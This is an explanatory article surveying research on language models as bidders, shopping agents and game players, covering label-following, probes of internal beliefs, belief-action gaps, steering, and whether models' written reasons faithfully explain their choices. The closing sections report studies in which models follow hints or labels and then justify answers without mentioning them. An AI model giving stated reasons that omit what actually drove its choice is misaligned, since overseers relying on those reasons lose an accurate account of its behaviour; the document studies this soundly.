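The other eight changes moved the average error by less than $1, and none had an effect distinguishable from chance. Five effects in the table were distinguishable from chance: the top three improvements and the increases in error from the risk-averse personality and the question about what others will do. The evidence for the top two improvements is borderline after a correction for testing 20 changes at once, although both helped all four models. A stricter test that treats the four models as four observations doesn't confirm any of the five effects.

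The risk-averse personality is the clearest example of label-following. A bidder who bids their value can never lose money in this auction, and a lower bid only gives up profitable wins, so a cautious bidder who understood the rules would still bid their value. With this personality, however, the average error rose by almost half.

The two most helpful changes are harder to classify. Both state a consequence of rules already in the prompt, so a perfect reasoner would have bid the same without them. By the definitions used here, the models failed a test of invariance, even though their bids improved. The statements may have helped the models understand the payment rule, or they may only have encouraged higher bids, which would also reduce the average error because most of the models bid too low.

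With the usual prompt, Claude bid above its value often enough that its bids averaged only $0.49 below it. Setting out the two outcomes hardly changed that average, but it cut the average gap between Claude's bids and its value from $2.02 to $1.11. This is evidence against the idea that setting out the outcomes simply pushes bids up. The risk-seeking personality did push Claude's bids up, to an average of $8.40 above its value.

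The short plans that models wrote before bidding don't resolve this question, because changes in the plans didn't match changes in the bids. Bids improved after the statement about "IF you win, not WHAT you pay", but none of the 600 plans repeated the point. Asking models for the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed worst cases from 2% to 43%, but the bids changed little.

A better test would use the same statement in a first-price auction, where it is false. A model that applied the auction's rules should still bid below its value, while one that followed the statement would bid its full value and earn nothing. Zhu and colleagues have tested false safety statements on newer models but have not released the results.

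They found similar effects in a school-choice task, where ranking schools honestly is the dominant strategy. The prompt listed a student's true preferences, so the model only had to copy them. On average, the four models still put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Explaining that a rejection sends the application to the next choice reduced this to 0.2%. Asking what other students believed the model would do raised it to 9.1%.

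### Menu descriptions

The "price to win" wording is an example of a menu description, which presents the options that the other bids leave open to a bidder. The bidder can either get the prize at a price set by those bids or get nothing. In principle, this makes it easier to see that bidding less can't lower the price.

The menu description doesn't seem to help people much in practice. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment by Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas in which it had no reliable effect. People's average error was $0.51 with the usual description and $0.55 with the menu description, and 37% and 34% of them, respectively, bid their value. The four older models didn't benefit from the menu description either.

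None of the prompts could help newer models much, because GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of only $0.03 with the usual description. The menu description raised Claude Sonnet 5's error from zero to $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $0.12 to $2.24, but did not affect the two GPT-5 models.

Claude Sonnet 5's plans show that it solved the wrong auction. In 145 of them, mostly written after the menu description, it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, in which three bidders each bid two thirds of their value. The menu description gives the payment rule clearly but leaves out the familiar phrase "second-highest bid". Claude Sonnet 5 probably relied on that phrase to recognise the auction, so its perfect bids under the usual description had depended partly on a label.

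People also respond to how a problem is described, so a model doing the same doesn't by itself show that it reasons superficially. But Claude Sonnet 5 solved the auction perfectly under the usual description and failed under an equivalent one. People were less accurate than the model under the usual description, but the new wording hardly affected them.

### The information in winning

In the auctions above, each bidder knew what the prize was worth to them. In a common-value auction, the prize is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows exactly how much. Suppose an oil field is worth $100 million and three companies estimate $90 million, $100 million and $110 million, which is correct on average. If each bids $5 million less than its estimate in a first-price auction, the third company wins with a bid of $105 million and loses $5 million. Economists call this the winner's curse.

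A company that wins learns that its rivals' estimates were lower, which is evidence that its own was too high. By then it is too late to change the bid, so a sensible bidder works out in advance what the prize would be worth if their estimate turned out to be the highest. If errors are equally likely to take any value between −*ε* and +*ε*, the highest of *n* estimates is too high on average by

*ε*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)

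When estimates can be off by up to 20 in either direction, the highest one is too high by an average of 10 with three bidders, 12 with four and 15 with seven. A bidder should therefore subtract more from their estimate when they have more rivals.

Shah and colleagues tested GPT-4o in common-value auctions with four to seven bidders. The table shows the winner's average profit:

| Bidders | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
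|---|---|---|
| 4 | −$2.54 | $1.30 |
| 5 | −$4.40 | $0.07 |
| 6 | −$5.46 | −$2.82 |
| 7 | −$5.55 | −$2.83 |

No winner made a profit in first-price auctions with seven bidders. Losses also grow with the number of bidders in experiments with people. Shah and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o suffers from the winner's curse.

GPT-4o also seems to have made a simpler mistake, which was to bid more than the prize could be worth. In the paper's common-value set-up, the prompt tells bidders that the prize is worth between $20 and $29, and each bidder's estimate can be wrong by up to $20 in either direction. If the auctions in the table used the same set-up, the prize was worth $24.50 on average, so an average loss of $5.55 means that the winning bid averaged about $30. A bidder could have avoided any risk of loss by never bidding above $20.

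With errors this large, any estimate between $9 and $40 gives no information about where in the range the prize lies. If all seven bidders bid the prize's expected worth given their own estimates, but ignored what winning would imply, the winner would lose less than $1 on average. Most of GPT-4o's losses therefore came from giving the noisy estimates too much weight and the stated range too little. To measure how well a model uses the information in winning, an experimenter would need a prize whose possible range is much wider than the errors.

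The same problem makes it hard to judge newer models. GPT-5 mini, which bid almost perfectly when it knew what the prize was worth to it, missed the paper's benchmark by 30% in the first-price common-value auction. But the standard formula for that benchmark assumes a wide range of possible prizes, so the benchmark isn't a reliable guide to the right bid here.

### Paintings without papers

*Do Language Models Deceive?*, a study from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, tested models as bidders in art auctions. The models recognised masterpieces from their images but valued them at very little when the listing had no provenance, the documented history of a work's origin and ownership. Adding provenance raised their valuations by orders of magnitude. The study concludes that models undervalue undocumented art because they have absorbed a market norm that puts provenance above visual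 merit.

But provenance is evidence of what a painting would sell for. Suppose an original is worth $50 million, a copy is worth $200, and one in 100,000 undocumented paintings that look like the original is genuine. An undocumented painting is worth about $700 on average. One with documents that make it 90% likely to be genuine is worth about $45 million on average. Recognising the image is a poor reason to bid high, because a good copy has the same image.

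The models' low valuations could therefore be sensible, and a well-informed buyer would show the same large increase. To test whether models also follow provenance as a label, an experimenter could state in every prompt that a laboratory had confirmed the painting as genuine, then add or remove the ownership history. Even then, buyers might reasonably pay more for a clear legal title. In a stricter version, the experimenter would state that the catalogue had assigned the ownership histories at random, so a model that still paid more for an impressive history would be following a label.

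### Shopping without an opponent

A shopper choosing between two products has to decide how much to trust the product page, because the seller may have written it to encourage a sale. The shopper does not need to predict an opponent's next move.

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models as shopping agents in a simulated online store. Each agent compared two products of the same kind and put the better one in its basket. The researchers added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" under the title of one product, and measured how many percentage points this added to its chance of being chosen. These are some of the average effects across ten such lines:

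| Chooser | Products as listed | Products with equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.9 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The effects were largest when the products had equal ratings and prices, but no people took that version of the test. With the products as listed, eight of the 17 models responded more strongly than people did, so the paper's conclusion that agents are more susceptible than people is true of only about half the models on this measure.

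Many of the added lines were also evidence. The most effective was a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the best-seller line. A free second item changes the payoff directly, and a recommendation is a reason to expect better quality. When two products have the same price and rating, even weak evidence can reasonably decide the choice, so a large effect in that case doesn't show that the model has a strong preference, as with the arbitrary codes described earlier.

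For some models, the added line was mostly a tie-breaker. Its effect on o3 fell from 48.4 points to 7.7 when the products also differed in rating and price, although the two comparisons used different pairs of products. The effect was still more than 30 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, so for these models the line often outweighed other differences.

The models also adjusted to what the user cared about. In a test of six models, expert recommendations had almost no effect when the prompt said that the user didn't trust experts, and almost completely determined the choice when it said that the user valued experts highly. We would expect this if the models treated a recommendation as evidence, although they largely ignored ratings and prices when the user valued experts.

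The order in which an agent saw the products is a clearer case of a label, since it carried no information about quality. GPT-4.1 nano was 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it saw that product first, and ratings and prices made almost no difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely to choose a product it saw first. The effect on people was 4 points, which could be due to chance.

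### Good and bad suggestions

A task with known payoffs lets researchers check whether following a recommendation is a good idea. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep and colleagues, 2026), published in *PNAS* in June, used such a task instead of shopping. An earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), describes it in detail for models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3-mini. The player chooses one of several baskets containing different numbers of prizes. The player can see how many points each type of prize is worth, but usually has to spend two points to see how many prizes of one type a basket contains.

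In some games, the researchers offered one basket as the default. It was always the one with the most prizes, so it was usually a good choice. People chose it 88% of the time when it was the default and 51% of the time otherwise. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini always chose it when it was the default, and they did well as a result. GPT-4o's average earnings rose from 162.7 to 179.5 points, while people's rose from 160.9 to 174.9.

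In other games, the researchers suggested a randomly chosen basket at the start and revealed one of its contents for free. People accepted this suggestion 37% of the time, while the models accepted it 62% to 99% of the time. People averaged 172 points, and no model averaged more than 159. Without the suggestion, GPT-4o had earned 171 points, the same as people.

The models followed both the useful default and the nearly useless suggestion more readily than people did. A player can't judge a recommendation without some idea of how it was chosen, so a fairer test would explain in the prompt that the default had the most prizes and that the suggestion was random. A model that used this information would still accept the default but would treat the suggested basket like any other, except for using the free information about its contents.

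The 2026 paper reports that some recent reasoning models respond to recommendations about as much as people do, but only in some configurations, which require substantial computation.

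## What models represent and what they act on

Choices alone rarely show why a model went wrong. A model that makes a bad move against a predictable opponent may have missed the pattern, or noticed it and failed to act on it. GPT-4 predicted an alternating partner's moves but didn't adapt to them, and the agents in the car sale correctly named the other side's priorities but still bargained badly. With open models, researchers can also examine the numbers the model computes as it reads the prompt, to see whether they contain information missing from its choices.

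Suppose a player earns these points in a repeated game:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 8 | 2 |
| **Play B** | 5 | 6 |

If *p* is the probability that the opponent plays A, then A is worth 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 6*p* and B is worth 5*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − *p*. The player should choose A only if *p* is above 4/7. If the opponent has played A in four of ten rounds, and that record is a fair guide to *p*, A is worth 4.4 and B is worth 5.6, so B is the best reply.

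A model can lose this evidence in three places:

- **Extraction:** nothing in the model's internal state reflects the opponent's preference for B.
- **Reporting:** the internal state reflects a *p* of about 0.4, but the model answers 0.6 when asked, which would make A the best reply.
- **Use:** the model has the right estimate and plays A anyway.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for all three failures in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They call the reporting failure an "observation-belief gap" and the use failure a "belief-action gap".

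Their matrix games had two actions, random payoffs between 0 and 10, and an opponent who played A with a fixed probability. In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each held one of 20 cards and bet over three rounds. In The Chameleon, four players took turns giving one-word clues to a secret word. One of them, the chameleon, did not know the word and had to blend in. The researchers tested five estimates: the opponent's mix of actions, the equilibrium of a matrix game, an opponent's card, the secret word and the chameleon's identity.

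### How a linear probe works

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and passes them through many layers before it chooses the next word. In gpt-oss 20B, each list has 2,880 numbers. No single number has to stand for "the opponent prefers B", but some combination of them might. A linear probe is a simple formula for finding such a combination. To estimate the opponent's mix, the researchers took these steps:

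1. They gave the model 4,000 separate games and recorded its hidden state as it chose the next action.
2. They paired each recording with the opponent's true probabilities.
3. They used 65% of the games to fit the formula softmax(*Wh* + *b*). Here *h* is the hidden state, *W* and *b* are the fitted weights and constants, and softmax turns the results into probabilities.
4. They used another 15% to choose settings, such as which layer to read.
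5. They measured the formula's accuracy on the remaining 20%.

A probe can succeed even if the model has computed nothing from the opponent's past moves. Those moves are in the prompt, and if the hidden state merely contains copies of them, the probe can do the counting itself. As a control for Llama, the researchers trained the same kind of predictor on the raw game information, namely the past actions and payoffs, the payoff table, the round number and any description of the possible opponents.

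This control estimated the opponent's mix almost as well as the probe did. But it did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or at telling which of two described types the opponent was, while the probe did much better at both. A linear formula can't calculate these answers from the raw numbers, so Llama's processing must have contributed something. However, any large network combines its inputs in complicated ways, and a probe can sometimes use those combinations even if the network is untrained. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of Llama would be a stricter test.

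### What models report

The researchers compared the probes' estimates with the models' answers to direct questions, such as which card an opponent was most likely to hold. The probes' estimates were more accurate in four of the five tasks. The exception was the secret word task, where the researchers did not train a probe but compared the hidden state with the model's own representations of the words.

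This comparison favours the probes. The probe for the opponent's mix learned from 2,600 solved games, while the model answered without any. Even a model with perfect access to its own hidden state would lack information about how the researchers generated the opponents. Adjusting the verbal answers with a formula fitted to the same 2,600 games would show how much of the probe's advantage comes from this training.

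Internal estimates were less accurate when they required several steps. When the prompt described two types of opponent, each with a fixed mix of actions, probes on the larger models identified the right type over 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had one mix for "blue" rounds and another for "red" rounds. It was sometimes close to chance (50%) when the types differed only in their payoffs, so that the model had to work out an equilibrium for each. The accuracy of a more flexible, nonlinear probe fell in the same way.

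Yet when the prompt included the payoff matrices, Llama chose a best reply 94% of the time in this last version and Qwen 86%, both higher than in the simplest version. The researchers suggest that the models may have reacted directly to the opponent's moves without identifying its type. This version may also have been easier to play well, because its games were zero-sum and, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors, a player's actions are equally good against an opponent at a mixed equilibrium. In the paper's sample prompt, an opponent of the first type would play A about 51% of the time, and the model would earn about 6.4 points whichever action it chose.

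The estimates also drifted away from Bayesian updating during long games. In one sample prompt, the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second 63%. If both are equally likely at the start, seeing one A should lower the probability of the first type from 50% to

0.28 / (0.28 + 0.63) ≈ 31%

The researchers measured how closely changes in a model's estimated odds matched the changes that Bayes' rule requires. The internal estimates followed the rule better than the verbal ones in early rounds, but their correlation with the correct changes fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's updates also became too small for the new evidence.

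Part of this drift may be a measurement problem. Seeing an A when the first type has a probability of 99% should lower that probability only to about 98%. A probe that is off by one or two points would still detect a fall from 50% to 31%, but could easily miss a fall from 99% to 98%.

The researchers retold the matrix games as meetings between chief executives, using prompts based on Lorè and Heydari's, without changing the payoffs or the history. The overall pattern remained, but the smaller models' estimates of the opponent's mix became substantially less accurate. The researchers suggest that the extra wording left these models with less capacity for the game. If so, a story can harm a model's play by making the evidence harder to extract, even if it doesn't change the model's preferences.

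### The cost of not using a belief

To measure the belief-action gap, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best reply to each decoded estimate in 1,000 matrix games per model and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own choice. In about 95% of games, the best reply would have earned more.

The researchers scored the probabilities that a model gave to A and B, so any probability on the worse action counts as a loss, even if the model usually prefers the better one. In the example, a model that plays B 99% of the time earns 5.588 points on average. The best reply earns 5.6, so switching to it would count as an improvement.

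Llama's average payoff, a more informative measure, was 34.4% of the way from random choice to perfect play. With two actions, a player would get the same result by choosing the better one about 67% of the time. Acting on Llama's decoded estimates would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

Some of Llama's losses were unrelated to its beliefs. When all the payoffs are random, a player has a dominant action, one that is best whatever the opponent does, in half of the games on average. A wrong choice there is a failure to compare payoffs. These games also make the decoded estimates look more useful than they are, because any estimate leads to the right action.

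The models also had some reason to distrust the record of the opponent's past moves. Their prompts described all players as wanting to maximise their payoffs, but the opponent's moves came from fixed probabilities unrelated to its payoffs. In one sample game, the opponent would always earn more by playing B. A model that expected the opponent to play B could sensibly depart from the best reply to the past moves. A cleaner test would use only games in which the best reply depends on what the model believes the opponent will do, and would explain in the prompt how the opponent chooses.

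*STOCKTAKE* (2026), which tests agents on long-running tasks, points out that a reference player who knows hidden facts will beat both an agent that never learned them and one that learned them but failed to act. A comparison isolates the failure to act only if the reference player has no information the agent lacked.

Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, measured consistency without probes. They had three older open models play five games, including two kinds of poker and Liar's Dice. After each choice, a separate prompt asked for the model's belief about what the opponent was hiding. The table shows how often the choice was a best reply to that belief, and how often a random choice would have been:

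| Model | Best reply to stated belief | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.8% | 37.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 43.1% | 37.5% |

OLMo's 39% was barely better than chance, so it is little evidence that the model used its beliefs. The beliefs were also poor. On average, repeating the starting probabilities throughout each hand would have come closer to the correct answer than any of the three models did. However, the answer counted as correct assumes that the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy, and only one of the four opponents did.

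The prompts may explain some of the mismatch between belief and action. The belief question described an opponent who could not be exploited, while the action prompt did not describe the opponent. Kingston and colleagues therefore treat the mismatch as an inconsistency between two answers, not as proof that the models ignored their beliefs.

### A preference for the letter A

Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best reply to its internal estimate, but when B was the best reply, B's probability was much lower and varied widely. Llama still favored A when Sobotka and colleagues listed B first, so its preference followed the letter rather than the position.

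The letters carried no information about payoffs or opponents, so this is a clear case of a label conflicting with evidence. It is also more serious than a preference among equally good options, because it lowers the model's score. In the example above, B is worth 1.2 points more than A. If the experimenter swapped the names of the player's two actions, the better move would be called A, and Llama would probably choose it more often.

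Some models repeat an action regardless of the evidence. In Leduc poker, a small two-round game, Mistral Nemo always made the same choice from a given set of legal actions, whatever cards it held. Constant play depended partly on the temperature setting. Kingston and colleagues tested three models and found completely constant play in 16 of 46 combinations of model, game and opponent at a temperature of zero, but in only 5 of 50 at 0.2.

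### Changing the internal estimate

If a model acts on an internal estimate, changing that estimate should change its choice. Sobotka and colleagues tested this by steering the model. While it ran, they added the probe's weights, multiplied by a constant, to its hidden state to push it towards a particular belief, such as that an opponent held a higher card. They then checked whether its choices became more like those it made when the belief was true.

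In the matrix games, steering had the intended effect in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. It worked only about half the time for gpt-oss in poker, and no better than chance in The Chameleon. The Chameleon result is weak evidence because the researchers had to steer with the untrained method for reading the secret word.

Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed choices much more and reduced Llama's preference for the letter A, but it did not consistently raise payoffs. A model told that its opponent plays A 40% of the time still has to work out that B is worth 5.6 points and A 4.4.

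Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar contrast in a task without an opponent. They had gpt-oss 20B find its way through a grid with a key and a locked door. Steering the hidden state near the end of its reasoning produced the intended move 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding random numbers did. They also tried adding a sentence to the reasoning saying that the model's second choice was correct. This changed the preferred move every time if the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed it in 9.6% of cases.

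The sentence and steering are not directly comparable, because the sentence gives an explicit instruction and affects every layer, while steering adjusts one part of the hidden state. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the entire hidden state over the last 12 tokens of reasoning with one from another decision, the model switched to that decision's move 20.8% of the time. Steering may have had a weak effect because it changed too little of what the model uses.

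They also report that the model's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better after reasoning, even though the probes located it less precisely on the grid. However, their measure depends on a formula for how much the model values each position. That formula predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. The better fit may therefore reflect a more accurate formula for the model's goals as well as better use of its beliefs.

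Steering can strongly affect a model's choices when it acts on the model's response to a label. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* reports that changing the value of a single direction in one layer of Llama 3 8B varied its probability of cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma between 0% and 92.5%. Without intervention, the model's intermediate layers leaned towards defecting, later layers swung sharply towards cooperating, and the final layer partly reversed the swing. The swing towards cooperating disappeared when the researchers renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", so it depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

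The method for finding that direction was less reliable than the direction's effect. When the researchers repeated the method with new prompts, they got an almost unrelated direction, which could raise the probability of cooperating to only 51%. They also withdrew an earlier claim that they could decode the equilibrium action from the model, because the signal came from mixing data from two versions of their code.

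*Persona Vectors in Games* describes steering models towards traits such as altruism and forgiveness. Steering changed both the models' choices and their justifications, but the two sometimes diverged, so a change in a model's explanation doesn't prove that its strategy has changed. Whether a model's written reasons faithfully explain its choice is a separate question from what a probe can decode.

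### Does the model use what a probe can read?

The main objection to probes is that even an accurate probe may read information that the model doesn't use in its decisions. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows this in networks trained on sequences of brackets. Probes could read three features of a sequence from the networks' hidden states. Removing two of them had almost no effect on performance, but blocking access to the third, the most recent unclosed bracket, made performance collapse.

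Sobotka and colleagues reply that they use "belief" only for an estimate that a linear formula can read when the model chooses its action, and they don't assume that the estimate controls the choice. They add that each part of the network begins by applying a linear formula to the hidden state, so information that a linear probe can read is available to the model. In Llama, the opponent's type became much easier to decode around layer 30, shortly before the model's next action did. It remained readable in the final layers, so the information was still present when the model made its choice.

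Similar evidence comes from outside games. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which models had to pick out the right value from competing ones. A probe recovered the correct answer in 74% of the cases that a model got wrong, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

The researchers' strongest reply is that the payoff comparison doesn't depend on how the model works inside. If the hidden state contains enough information for better play, the model has missed an opportunity. The argument is sound, but it supports a weaker claim than that the model believed one thing and did another. The payoff result uses estimates of the opponent's mix of moves, which the control could derive almost as well from the raw history, so the "internal belief" may be little more than a count of moves already in the prompt.

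The models' verbal answers are better evidence of a belief-action gap. Sobotka and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated best replies to the models' stated estimates. If a model can give a useful estimate when asked but plays as if it didn't have one, the gap is evident without a probe.

### Newer models

The three main models are mid-sized, and the researchers ran two of them in compressed form. Qwen3 models gave similar results without compression and without instruction training, so neither compression nor instruction training seems to explain the findings. Model size could still matter, and so could letting models reason before they answer.

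The researchers therefore repeated the verbal tests on GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, but GPT-5.4 mini did not. The companies don't give outsiders access to these models' hidden states, so the researchers couldn't check whether the models' internal estimates were better than their verbal ones.

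The two reasoning models gave much more accurate estimates in almost every task. They also identified opponents better when each type had separate mixes for blue and red rounds, whereas this change had made the open models worse at it. The separate mixes provide more evidence to a player who can combine them. The reasoning models' updating still drifted from Bayes' rule in longer games, but more slowly.

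GPT-5.4 mini also had a letter preference, but for B instead of A. The reasoning models mostly had none. Claude's scratchpad often included its belief about the opponent, which may have helped in the same way as writing the belief into Llama's prompt.

GPT-5.4 mini almost closed the belief-action gap in games with two actions, where a best reply to its own stated belief would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of trials. With three actions, the figure more than tripled to 28.1%, although adding a third action would make random play wrong only a third more often (two times in three instead of one in two). The model's success in two-action games is therefore a poor guide to how it will use its beliefs in larger ones.

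## Whether stated reasons explain the move

Outsiders can't read the hidden states of most commercial models, so a model's written reasons are often the only account of how it chose. That account is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that the stated reasons match the factors that produced the choice.

A model's stated reasons can be faithful to how it chose a move without being plausible enough to convince a reader or correct in supporting the best action. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, mention a network that reached grandmaster-level chess without explicit search through possible continuations. If a language model chose a move this way and then justified it with three lines of analysis, the analysis could be correct without describing how the model found the move. Of the 84 groups of recent chess studies that they classified, 63 examined how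 a player selects a move, but only five evaluated whether reasoning was faithful.

### One sale, four explanations

Suppose a model is selling a camera, and its only instruction is to get as much value as possible for the owner. The owner values the camera at $200. Buyer A offers $240 and buyer B offers $260, both in cash. The prompt describes buyer A as "a loyal customer" but includes a note that a coin toss decided which buyer got that description. The offers are decision-relevant evidence and the description is a placebo label, so the best action is to sell to B.

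| Case | Choice | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the label and says so | Sells to A | A is a loyal customer |
| Follows the label but cites evidence | Sells to A | $240 is well above $200 |
| Cites evidence and uses it | Sells to B | $260 is the highest offer |
| Cites evidence and acts on neither | Keeps the camera | $260 is the highest offer |

A model that favours the loyal customer and says so makes a bad decision but explains it faithfully, so following a label does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful. A model that keeps the camera has the right information but fails to act on it, much as the agents in the car sale listed the other side's priorities accurately and still traded badly.

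A model that follows the label but cites evidence is the hardest case to recognise, because everything it writes is true. The model might instead have accepted $240 because it was the first offer above $200, which would be poor reasoning, but its explanation would be faithful. An experimenter could test this by removing the label or giving it to buyer B. If the model's choice changes with the label and its explanation never mentions the label, the explanation leaves out a factor that determined the sale.

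Models don't always give the same answer twice, so this test needs many runs. Suppose a model sells to A in 90 of 100 runs with the label and 30 of 100 without it, and mentions the label in only five explanations. If those rates are accurate, the label changed the model's choice in at least 60 of the 100 runs that included it, and in at least 55 of those 60 the model's explanation doesn't mention the label.

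A good choice needs checking too. If B's offer falls to $220, a model that really compares the offers should switch to A.

### Earlier work on unfaithful explanations

Researchers first ran this kind of test on models that were answering questions. In *Language models don't always say what they think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues found that models followed misleading features of a prompt and then justified their answers without mentioning those features. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, extended the work to models trained to reason at length. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), these models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

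If hints are usually right, a hint is evidence and following it is sensible. But an explanation that omits the hint that determined the answer is still unfaithful, just as it would be if it omitted a meaningless label that did so.

### Can a reader recover a chess move from its explanation?

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested whether explanations contain enough information to identify the moves they justify. GPT-4.1 mini chose and explained moves in 200 endgame puzzles with known solutions. Parfenova removed explicit mentions of the move from each explanation, then asked a second model to work out the move from the position and the remaining text.

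When GPT-4.1 mini was also the decoder, it recovered its original move 38% to 40% of the time, depending on the style of explanation, and the correct solution only 6% to 9% of the time. This may say little about the explanations, because GPT-4.1 mini might choose the same move again just from seeing the position. The tests that measured what a decoder could do with the position alone used other models. These are the shares of GPT-4.1 mini's moves that they recovered in 50 of the puzzles:

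| Information given to the decoder | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and explanation with the move removed | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The full explanations helped mainly because they revealed the move. With the move removed, they improved on the position alone by so little that the difference could be chance. The decoders also often failed to return a usable move. Given only the position, Llama returned one 51% of the time and Qwen 38%.

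Even a high recovery rate wouldn't prove that the explanations were faithful. A model could choose a move for one reason and then invent a different justification that still let a decoder identify the move perfectly. Conversely, "I played the first move that came to mind" might be completely faithful but wouldn't help a decoder identify the move. Parfenova therefore treats recovery as a proxy for faithfulness, not as direct evidence of how the model reached its decision.

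In a second test, Parfenova had Qwen2.5 32B rank every legal move in 50 positions, with and without GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, to see how the explanations affected the probability of each move. Each move's score was the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens, or pieces of text, that spell it.

Full explanations raised the share of positions in which GPT-4.1 mini's move ranked first from 8–10% to 40–60%, but they did not improve the correct move's ranking. They also had no reliable effect on that ranking when Parfenova removed all clues to the move, including squares and piece names. This is a severe test because a real reason for a chess move often can't be given without naming a square.

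Explanations taken from other puzzles made Qwen's rankings worse. The share of positions in which the correct move ranked in the top three fell from 42% to 26% with brief explanations, and from 40% to 22% with explanations written as calculations. An explanation of a different position works like a placebo label, because it sounds relevant but carries no information about the right move. The result shows that written reasons can influence a model that reads them, but not what produced GPT-4.1 mini's moves, since Qwen was the model reading them.

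Chess vocabulary in an explanation was a poor guide to whether the move was correct. In rook endings, GPT-4.1 mini's moves were recovered more often when its explanations used concepts typical of those endings (52% against 40%), but they were correct less often (9% against 14%). In pawn endings, moves explained with the expected concepts were recovered much more often (55% against 26%) but were correct only slightly more often (14% against 11%).

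### Judges that see meaningless badges

The chess study did not change a label and check whether the explanation mentioned it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, came closer to that test in May with models that judged pairs of summaries. They start from a formal definition of a faithful explanation:

Pr(*r* | *X*, *e*) = Pr(*r* | *X*)

Once we know the relevant evidence *X* in the texts, the explanation *e* should add no information about the judge's ranking *r*. But suppose a judge chooses at random between two equally good summaries and honestly writes, "They were equal, so I picked the first at random." This explanation is faithful, but it violates the condition because it reveals the ranking.

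Because their definition is hard to check, the researchers test whether the ranking and measurable features of the explanation are invariant. They call this invariance a necessary condition for reliable explanations, but faithfulness as defined here doesn't require it. A judge that followed a label and admitted it would fail the test even though its explanation was faithful.

The judges were five small open models, and in most experiments the same language model had written both summaries. Under the "true" labels, summary 1 was the work of a language model and summary 2 the work of an older summarising method, although this was false for summary 2 in those pairs. The flipped labels were supposed to reverse this description, and the placebo labels were credible-looking badges that carried no information. The table shows how often each judge preferred summary 1 in 1,000 comparisons with an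 ordinary prompt:

| Judge | No labels | True labels | Flipped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The results for flipped labels are hard to interpret. A judge that favoured whichever summary had the language-model label should have switched to summary 2, but all five judges still preferred summary 1. The paper's main text calls this almost no movement towards the misleading label, while its appendix calls it strong label-following.

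Comparing placebo labels with no labels gives a clearer result, because the texts stayed the same and the labels carried no information. The labels moved four judges towards summary 1 and Qwen towards summary 2. But the summaries were close in quality. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties, so even a slight preference for a label could have decided most verdicts.

The judges could also declare a tie, but never did with the ordinary prompt. When a second prompt listed four criteria, they declared ties in 71% to 84% of comparisons without labels, but in only 10% to 24% with placebo badges. In a third procedure, the judges first had to write notes with supporting quotations, then score the summaries using only those notes. Ties were then almost equally common without labels (82% to 94%) and with placebo badges (82% to 93%).

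This looks like a useful safeguard, but a judge that called every pair a tie would be just as steady.

According to the printed prompts, the first two formats put the verdict before the explanation. The explanations therefore could not have caused the verdicts, though they could still have been accurate about the real causes. This order also made the prompt with four criteria a weak test of whether reasoning first protects a judge from labels.

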